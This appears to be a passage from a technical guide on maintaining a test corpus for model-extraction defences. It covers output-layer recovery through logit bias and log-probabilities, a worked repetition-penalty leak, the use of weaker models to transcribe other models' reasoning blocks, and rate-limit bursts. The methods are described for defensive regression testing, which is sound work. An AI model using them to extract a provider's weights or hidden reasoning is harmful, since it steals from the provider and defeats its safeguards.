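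The threshold of a 100-fold drop is provisional. The drop was far larger in Khilar's least noisy simulations, but a real model's smallest genuine singular values may be much smaller than a simulated one's. The team should reset the threshold after its first few runs. It should also calculate the expected dimension from the model's internal vectors instead of copying it from the configuration file, because some models, such as GPT-2 Small, don't use every dimension.

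Running the attack on the vulnerable build, a version of the system with the defence switched off, shows whether the test works. An endpoint might reject all 3,072 requests because the tester's key has expired or the generator has formatted them badly. Checking the reason for each refusal catches some of these mistakes, but it can't show that the queries would have recovered anything. If the attack also fails on the vulnerable build, the test is broken, and its earlier passes don't show that the defence works.

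The pass rule depends on the provider's policy. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores both settings instead of refusing them, so it would fail this rule without leaking anything. A suitable rule there would require the response to contain no log-probabilities. If a provider adds noise to its log-probabilities, the rule must set a limit on the measured leakage, and the record must also include the number of repeats and the confidence level. NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* lists similar settings for its scanner.

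Even a clear pass covers only one route to the hidden dimension. A client who can still set logit bias could recover the same 12,288 differences from the chosen tokens alone. This would take about 45,000 requests with the best text-only method of 2024. That route needs a separate test with a larger request budget and a different component responsible for blocking it.

### The reference endpoint

The tests run on a reference endpoint, which is a test copy of the production endpoint with a known model. Apart from the model, it should match production as closely as possible, with the same validator, sampler, rate limiter and settings. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending attacks to the system's API instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes any filters in between.

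Tests for different attacks need different models. TinyStories-260K is enough for tests of the output layer. Equation-solving tests need a small classifier with numerical inputs. Tests of hidden reasoning need an open reasoning model, and tests of copying need an open teacher and a student large enough to benefit from the teacher's answers. Because results vary so much between models, the more important tests should run on at least two.

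Testing against the reference endpoint also protects the production model, because a successful attack on the production model would leave part of its weights in the test results. *I Stolenly Swear* notes that current law protects models as trade secrets, so an owner whose model leaks can no longer use the law to protect its ownership.

However, a small model is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a large one, which may have a wider output layer and use less precise arithmetic. Production settings can also drift from those of the test copy, so the team should send a few harmless requests to the live endpoint as well. One request that combines logit bias with log-probabilities is enough to check that the validator's rule is active there, and it reveals almost nothing about the model even if the rule has failed.

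### How cases enter the corpus

Published papers are the obvious source of tests. For example, Chen and Gong found that rounding reveals the size of the logits, and this finding can be turned directly into a test of the sampler. The tester gives the sampler two sets of logits that differ only by a constant, adds the same biases to both, and requires the sampler to choose the same token for both. Chen and Gong used the same comparison to check their fix. The test needs neither a network connection nor a trained model, so it can run on every change.

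Incidents provide test cases that researchers may not have thought of or that a provider had dismissed. For the replay campaign against OpenAI, a regression test can save a reasoning block, send it in a new conversation and check that the server rejects or drops it. As with the invalid curve, the test doesn't need the rest of the attack, so the corpus doesn't have to contain prompts that make a model transcribe its reasoning.

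Bug reports are most useful when they come with a test. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the replays that Matthew Green had reported. A small program that sent the block and checked the answer for a known number would have given both sides the same test to run, though it might not have changed OpenAI's response.

The team can also vary old cases, as a fuzzer does. For example, the team can repeat the hidden-dimension test on every supported version of the API, with streaming on and off, and with fewer biased tokens. Bleichenbacher and Duong treat weak default settings as security flaws, so one variant should omit every optional setting and check which fields the endpoint returns.

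Before a case joins the corpus, its attack should succeed on the vulnerable build and fail on the repaired one, and someone other than the case's author should reproduce both results. The team should then remove any steps the attack doesn't need. A short test uses fewer resources, and when it fails, an engineer has fewer possible causes to examine.

### Counting coverage

The number of tests is a poor measure of coverage, because 50 variants of one attack may all depend on the same fault. Comparing the corpus with the known attack classes and the fields the endpoint returns gives a better measure. The table makes this comparison for an invented corpus of 17 tests. A dash marks a combination of attack class and field for which the team knows of no attack.

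| Attack class | Log-probabilities | Text | Reasoning summaries and blocks | Token counts and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the output layer | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| Training a copy | 1 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Recovering hidden reasoning | – | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Recovering structure through side channels | – | – | – | 0 |

The corpus covers six of the nine combinations with known attacks. It has no tests for reasoning summaries, which is a serious gap because Javaheri and colleagues showed that a weak model can rebuild useful solutions from summaries. The team could add those tests before writing a sixth test for reasoning blocks.

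OWASP AI Exchange advises teams to set minimum coverage in advance and to report what they left untested, because "coverage gaps are findings". Promptfoo similarly lists ATLAS categories that it can't test. A team that deleted the bottom row of the table would raise its coverage from six out of nine to six out of eight without testing anything new.

A filled cell can still contain a weak test, so the team should record the largest budget it has tried in each cell. A copying test with 1,000 queries is little evidence about what an attacker could do with a million. The team should also review the dashes whenever a new paper appears. Before October 2026, a table that listed the shift common to all logits as a separate target would have had a dash for it under text.

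### Benign cases

A validator that refused every request would pass every attack test. The corpus therefore needs benign cases, in which an honest customer does something similar to an attack and the system has to allow it. OWASP AI Exchange calls this positive testing. It also advises checking that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them, because otherwise a tester can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

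The hidden-dimension test needs at least two benign test cases alongside it. In one, a customer uses logit bias to keep a word out of an answer and doesn't ask for log-probabilities. In the other, a customer asks for log-probabilities to see how confident the model is and sets no bias. The endpoint should answer both. If it rejects them along with the attack, the cause may be an outage or an overly broad rule.

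Other components need different benign tests. A test that moves a reasoning block to a new conversation should be paired with one where a developer's program correctly returns the block after a tool call. Another benign test should shorten a long conversation the way the provider recommends and check that the model can continue. For a traffic detector, the benign tests should include a company running a standard mathematics benchmark from ten accounts, because the topic-shift detector Khilar tested flagged this every time.

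Some benign cases may fail under every defence that stops the attack. The team shouldn't delete these cases to get a clean report. It can record each one as an accepted failure, with the customers affected and the person who accepted it, and review it when a better defence appears. It is better to invent the conversations in the corpus than to use customers' real ones, which would make the corpus another store of private data.

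### Held-out cases

Engineers who see the same tests every day may write defences that fit those tests too closely. Suppose someone fixes the validator so that it refuses requests that bias exactly five tokens and ask for log-probabilities. The stored test passes, but an attacker can still bias four tokens and use the model's own top choice as the reference.

The team should therefore withhold some test cases from the people who build the defences. These cases should use a different variant of the attack or, better, a different method of reaching the same target. Changing only the random seed produces queries that follow the same pattern, so they would catch only a defence that had memorised particular prompts. A fixed test would have missed how much weaker antidistillation sampling became when Libon and colleagues allowed two calls per question.

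A separate group can run the held-out set before each major release and report only how many cases passed. Even this count leaks information if engineers can request a new one after every small change, so the group should limit the number of runs. When a case fails, the engineers need its details to repair the fault, so the group discloses the case, moves it to the ordinary corpus and writes a replacement.

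Held-out cases still come from attacks someone on the team could think of. OWASP AI Exchange makes the same point about testing tools, which often implement published attacks and won't necessarily protect against new ones.

### Retiring stale cases

Old cases take time and money to run, and some no longer test anything useful. The provider may have withdrawn the field that an attack used, or a cheaper attack may have made an expensive one redundant. A test can also go stale while still passing, for instance if a change in the request format makes the server reject its queries for an unrelated reason. Running every case on the vulnerable build at each review exposes this problem.

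When a field disappears, the team can replace the full attack with a quick check that the field is still missing. The team should archive the original test, because fields can come back. Wycheproof still offers its original test data under a version label but directs users to the newer files.

The record for each retired case should include who retired it, why, and when it should be restored. The hidden-dimension test, for example, would be restored if there were any plan to offer log-probabilities again. Reviewing the remaining cases once a year is a reasonable minimum, with an extra review whenever a field is added to or removed from the API.

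### Keeping the corpus from helping attackers

A mature corpus would be valuable to an attacker because it would contain working query generators, a list of attacks that the provider takes seriously and, most usefully, a record of the tests that currently fail.

The parts of the corpus need different levels of protection. Records of published attacks on open models can be public, because an attacker can already read the papers. RAND rates model extraction as low to moderate in difficulty and says it is relatively easy without safeguards. Hiding well-known methods would therefore probably hinder small providers more than competent attackers. Current failures, held-out cases and any prompts that make a model reveal its reasoning should be available only to the people who need them. Wycheproof set a precedent in 2016 by withholding some of its tests while vendors fixed the bugs.

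The query generators should accept only the address of the reference endpoint, and the machines that run them should be unable to reach anything else on the internet. The address check mainly prevents accidents, such as an engineer pointing a large test at another company's service, because anyone who stole a generator could remove it. The few checks on the live endpoint can use a separate program with a very small query budget.

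Real reasoning blocks can contain passwords and API keys, so a replay test should use blocks from the reference model with invented secrets planted in them. The planted secrets also make a leak easy to recognise. The team should log who opens the restricted cases, and delete recovered weights and student models once it has recorded the scores.

Outsiders can't check a private corpus, and other providers can't learn from it. One compromise is to publish each case once the affected providers have repaired the fault, or by a deadline agreed at the time of the report, so that a slow repair doesn't keep the case secret indefinitely.

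## Running the corpus against the parts of a serving system

When an extraction test fails on a complete serving system, an engineer has to find out which component caused the failure. Testing each component alone first makes this much easier, provided the team has written down what each one must guarantee.

### What each component must guarantee

| Component | Property it must keep | How to test it alone |
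|---|---|---|
| Request validator | No forbidden combination of settings reaches the model | Send every pair of settings for every model, with a stand-in for the model that records what arrives |
| Logit processor | Two sets of logits that differ only by a constant give the same result | Feed it shifted copies with the same biases |
| Sampler | Its choice depends only on the processed logits, the client's settings and the random seed | Compare its choices with those of a simple, slow version |
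| Response formatter | Responses contain only the permitted fields, even in streamed answers and error messages | Give it an internal response with every field filled in, and list what comes out |
| Reasoning-block verifier | A model reads a block only in its original conversation, and only if the policy permits that model and account | Change one message, tool, model or account at a time |
| Rate limiter | A client can't exceed the query or token limit by changing keys or API versions, or by timing its requests | Use a simulated clock and send bursts on either side of each reset |
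| Account linker | Accounts with planted connections end up in one group, and unrelated accounts stay out of it | Use invented accounts, some of which share a card or an address |
| Traffic detector | It raises an alarm within a set number of attack queries and keeps to a set false-alarm rate | Replay stored traffic |

The validator needs a separate run for each model because its rules can differ between models. For example, Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* states that Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects any request that disables thinking, whereas Claude Opus 5 rejects such requests only at the two highest effort settings.

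The query bursts in the corpus test the rate limiter for a common mistake, resetting the count at fixed times. If a limit of 1,000 queries an hour resets on the hour, a client can send 1,000 at 1:59 and another 1,000 at 2:00.

### Safe parts that leak together

Components that pass their own tests can still leak when combined. Suppose an endpoint returns only the chosen token but lets clients set logit bias and a repetition penalty, which in one common form divides a token's logit by a number the client sets if the logit is positive and the token has already appeared. With exact arithmetic, logit bias alone reveals only the differences between logits, but a client who uses both settings can find the logits themselves.

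If two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 and the first has already appeared, the client measures a gap of 2 with the penalty off. A penalty of 1.1 lowers the first logit to 27.27, which changes the gap to −0.73, a drop of 2.73. Dividing a number by 1.1 removes one eleventh of it, so the original logit was 11 × 2.73, or about 30.

Chen and Gong tested subtracting the highest logit as a repair. This doesn't close this route if the subtraction comes after the penalty, because the penalty has already changed the gap. Subtracting before the penalty closes the route, but the top logit is then zero, so the penalty no longer affects it. A test of the logit processor with penalties switched off would miss the problem.

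If the account linker correctly groups 40 accounts but the rate limiter never reads the groups, the accounts' owner gets 40 times the intended limit.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a real case of interacting faults, which made answers worse but leaked nothing. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that one version of their sampler occasionally dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. When they rewrote the code in August 2025 and removed the workaround, they exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had masked. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A component test that adds its own logging could therefore pass while the same code fails in production.

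### When to run each test

Exact checks can run on every code change, since most need no trained model and finish quickly. Attacks that send many queries can run at each release instead. A full extraction takes far more queries than the hidden-dimension test. Chen and Gong needed about 1.4 million token choices to extract the output layer of TinyStories-260K from 96 inputs.

Student training takes longest, so twice a year is a reasonable interval, with an extra run for each new model.

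Tests in which an agent works through a whole task are also expensive. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that 50 scenarios with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 on a frontier model, at $5 to $15 a trial. Stored traffic reduces some costs because the detector and the account linker can process it again without calling a model. But it can't show how a new version of the system would answer, so it can't be used to test the validator or the formatter.

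Some changes call for tests ahead of schedule:

| Change | Tests to rerun | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New serving engine | Logit processor, sampler and output-layer attacks | The engine may do the same steps in a different order |
| New numerical format | The same tests, with recalculated biases | Rounding happens at different points |
| New API field or setting | Validator, formatter and every attack that could use the field | Old rules don't mention it |
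| New model in a family | Reasoning-block verifier, validator and student training | Each new model can read blocks and write them |
| New cloud host or routing rule | All exact checks, on that route | Requests may bypass a component |

A new feature can also make an old test irrelevant. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced message threads, which keep a conversation on the server so that the client sends only new messages. Many tests of the reasoning-block verifier edit the earlier messages that a client resends, so they don't apply to threads. A team that uses threads would need new tests that try to continue a thread from another account or after it has expired.

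### A constructed regression in the logit processor

In this invented example, a provider moves to a faster serving engine. The old engine subtracted the highest logit before adding the client's bias, an order that closes the rounding leak Chen and Gong found. The new one adds the bias first and subtracts the maximum later, inside the softmax. The order makes no difference to customers who set no bias, so the provider's quality tests pass.

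Changing the engine triggers the shift test, which applies the same biases to Chen and Gong's two pairs of logits, (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875). The old engine chose the second token for both pairs, but the new engine chooses the first token for one of them, so the test fails.

The test still fails when an engineer subtracts the maximum immediately after adding the bias, and passes once the subtraction comes first.

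More pairs of logits would make the test stronger, but one set in each pair has to be an exact shifted copy of the other. Chen and Gong give the example of logits of 1 and 1 − 1/2²⁴. If the tester adds 2²⁴ to both, rounding makes them equal, and a correct processor could fail the test. They avoided this in their experiment by rounding the logits to a coarse grid before shifting them.

The repair also needs a benign test to show that logit bias still works. The test should use biases well away from the point where two tokens tie, because the repair can change the chosen token near that point. It did so in 369 of the 3,168 near-tie cases that Chen and Gong tried.

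If the engine's numerical format later changed, the shift test could pass even on a vulnerable build. If the engine stored biases in the coarser BF16 format, it would round the test's second bias, 4 + 3/2²¹, to 4, and even the faulty processor would treat both pairs alike. Chen and Gong checked every BF16 bias between −100 and 100 and found none that separates these two pairs. If the additions also used lower precision, suitably scaled biases would expose the leak again. The query generator should therefore calculate its biases from the format in use, and running the test on the vulnerable build would show whether they are correct.

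### A constructed regression in the reasoning-block verifier

In another invented example, a provider offers three models called Large, Medium and Small. The verifier uses a list of forbidden pairs to stop the two weaker models from reading Large's reasoning blocks. The provider then prepares to release Small 2 but doesn't add it to the list. Small 2 is cheap and has had little training in refusing to reveal hidden reasoning, so an attacker could use it to transcribe Large's blocks, the way Panfilov and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5.

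The stored test builds its cases from the list of models due to go live. The release raises the number of models from three to four, and the combinations of writer and reader from nine to 16. The reference endpoint runs small open models under the production names. For each combination, the test sends a saved block containing an invented nine-digit number and records the text that reaches the reader. The number in Large's block reaches Small 2, so the test fails before the release.

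The engineer replaces the list with one of permitted pairs, so that the verifier drops any block whose pair nobody has approved. Adding Small 2 to the old list would have fixed the fault only until the next release. A new test with a made-up model name checks this rule. A benign test switches a conversation from Large to Small 2 and back. Anthropic says its own API drops blocks that the new model can't read and lets the original model read them again when the developer switches back.

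The expected result for each pair has to come from the provider's policy. Anthropic's published rules still let Haiku 4.5 read blocks from Opus 4.8, which is one of the pairs Panfilov and colleagues used. Their attack had stopped working by August, so that pair is presumably protected by other defences, which also need tests.

Blocks in an old format need tests that depend on the date. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers accept old and new blocks for a fixed period and then refuse everything encrypted with the old keys. The tests should check that the server accepts an old block the day before the deadline and refuses it the day after. Panfilov and colleagues also propose that a server never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary use, because clients resend the whole conversation on every turn.

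### How many failed attacks are enough

The team needs no statistics when a validator answers a request it should have refused. But an attack that depends on sampled text may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the team has to repeat it.

If an attack succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after N failures:

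p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If an attack fails in all of 50 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is about 6%, and if it fails in all of 300, the bound is about 1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same formula to bound the false-alarm rate of a detector of AI-written text, and calculates that a bound below 0.1% requires 2,995 trials.

Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. At that rate, 10,000 attempts to recover a reasoning trace would yield about 100 traces.

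Checking whether an old leak has fully reopened takes far fewer trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a failed attack is informative only if the attack would have been more likely to succeed on an unsafe system. Suppose an attack works on 90% of attempts against the vulnerable build and 10% against the repaired one. One failure is then nine times as likely on the repaired build, and two failures are 81 times as likely. If the attack works 90% of the time on both builds, a failure doesn't help the tester tell them apart. The team should therefore measure the success rate on both.

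These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If 300 trials consist of ten prompts repeated 30 times, and success depends only on the prompt, the team effectively has ten trials and an upper bound of 26%. The calculations also assume that the number of trials was fixed in advance. A team that stops as soon as the results look good needs a sequential test instead.

Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict, inconclusive, for tests whose results could still be due to chance. With 300 trials and a limit of 1%, the exact 95% bounds work out as follows:

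- No successes is a pass, because the upper bound is below 1%.
- One to six successes is inconclusive, and the team needs more trials.
- Seven or more is a fail, because the lower bound is above 1%.

This rule suits defences that the provider expects to fail occasionally, such as refusal training. But if a reasoning block gets past the verifier even once in 300 trials, the team has found a fault.

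Sequential tests can save money because they stop once the evidence is clear. They cut the number of trials by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments, which measured how well agents performed tasks.

A large corpus also produces false failures. If each of 100 statistical tests has a 5% chance of failing on a sound system, about five will fail per run on average. The team can set a stricter threshold for each test, or rerun failed tests with a fresh set of trials, choosing the number of trials beforehand.

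### Seeds, noise and hardware

Fixing the random seed makes the sampler repeat its choices, which helps an engineer reproduce a failure. But 300 runs with the same prompt and seed don't count as 300 separate trials, because they are close to one run repeated 300 times.

Even with a fixed seed, the answers may change. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens, even though it always chose the most likely token.

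vLLM's *Reproducibility* says that the serving engine doesn't guarantee repeatable results by default. vLLM's *Batch invariance* describes a mode in which the same input gives the same output however the server groups requests, but repeatability still requires the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. The test record should therefore name both. A team could switch this mode on for exact comparisons and leave it off for attacks before a release, so that those attacks face the same variation as in production.

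Noise can also defeat a weak attack and make a defence look stronger than it is. Chen and Gong simulated an endpoint that gave the wrong token in 10% of comparisons. An attack that asked each question once recovered the logits in 17 of 2,520 trials. A version that repeated each question until the evidence was strong enough succeeded in 2,502 trials, using about five times as many queries. Repeating the weaker attack 300 times would only give a more precise estimate of its low success rate.

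### Flaky tests and slow drift

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others without any change to the code. Bhardwaj cites research that found 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects were flaky. Developers often rerun such a test and accept the first pass, which is dangerous for a security test. If a leak appears in 30% of runs, developers who accept any pass in three attempts will catch it 3% of the time, compared with 66% if they investigate any failure.

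An intermittent failure may also be the only sign of a real fault. Anthropic's compiler bug affected only certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Some flakiness comes from tests that expect one exact answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends checking relations that should hold across runs, although it says nobody has a comprehensive framework for managing randomness in AI agents. The shift test already does this by requiring two choices to match without specifying which token is right.

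Leakage can also increase too slowly for any single release to fail. Suppose a detector needs 900 attack queries on average to raise an alarm, and repeated runs on an unchanged build have a standard deviation of 20. The team might set its drift threshold at three standard deviations, or 60 queries. The detector then needs 940 queries on the next release and 985 on the one after it. Both releases pass if each is compared only with the one before it, but the second is 85 queries worse than the original 900 and fails against that baseline. The team should therefore keep a fixed baseline and change it only after someone has reviewed the reason for the change.

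### Staging and production

Staging is a private copy of the serving system where engineers test changes before release. It usually has less traffic than production, fewer kinds of server and nearly empty caches. A request that reads from a cache may skip steps that a new request goes through, so a staging test should send each request twice and compare the fields in the two responses.

Routing is harder to reproduce. In August 2025 Anthropic began misrouting some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing later made the problem far worse. The share of misrouted requests also differed across Anthropic's own API and the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The last column gives the number of independent requests a tester would need for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server.

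| Route | Misrouted requests | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, at first | 0.8% | 373 |
| Anthropic's API, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | Over 748,000 |

These requests would also have to come from separate sessions, because Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. The misrouted requests got worse answers, and Anthropic reported no leak. But random checks would be just as slow to find an outdated validator on one group of servers. A provider can avoid this delay by sending the exact checks directly to every group of servers.

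Cloud hosts can also apply different rules. For reasoning blocks, Anthropic defines an account as the customer's organisation on its own API, an AWS account on Bedrock, and a Google Cloud project on the version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic automatically links accounts within the same AWS or Google Cloud organisation. Moving a block between linked accounts is allowed, so the tester needs accounts in separate organisations. The tester also can't assume that a setting works because a host accepts it. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Bedrock and Google Cloud accept one optional header for every model and ignore it where the model doesn't support the feature.

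Differences between hosts can also cause errors for legitimate users. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records an incident on 23 January in which reasoning blocks from one platform caused errors on another. Until the problem was fixed, Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between its own API, Bedrock and Vertex AI. A benign test that carried a conversation from one host to another could have caught this.

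Some companies have responded to incidents by testing in production. After its routing problem, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. LiteLLM, whose software gives developers one interface to many providers' models, took a similar approach. According to its *Bedrock invoke prompt caching incident*, in July it added tests on live Bedrock that fail if a certain kind of message makes a conversation lose its cached text, then extended them to Vertex AI and Azure. It also runs a weekly load test on live services. Both companies were trying to prevent poor answers or high costs, so their experience supports testing on every host but doesn't show how many extraction leaks such tests would catch.
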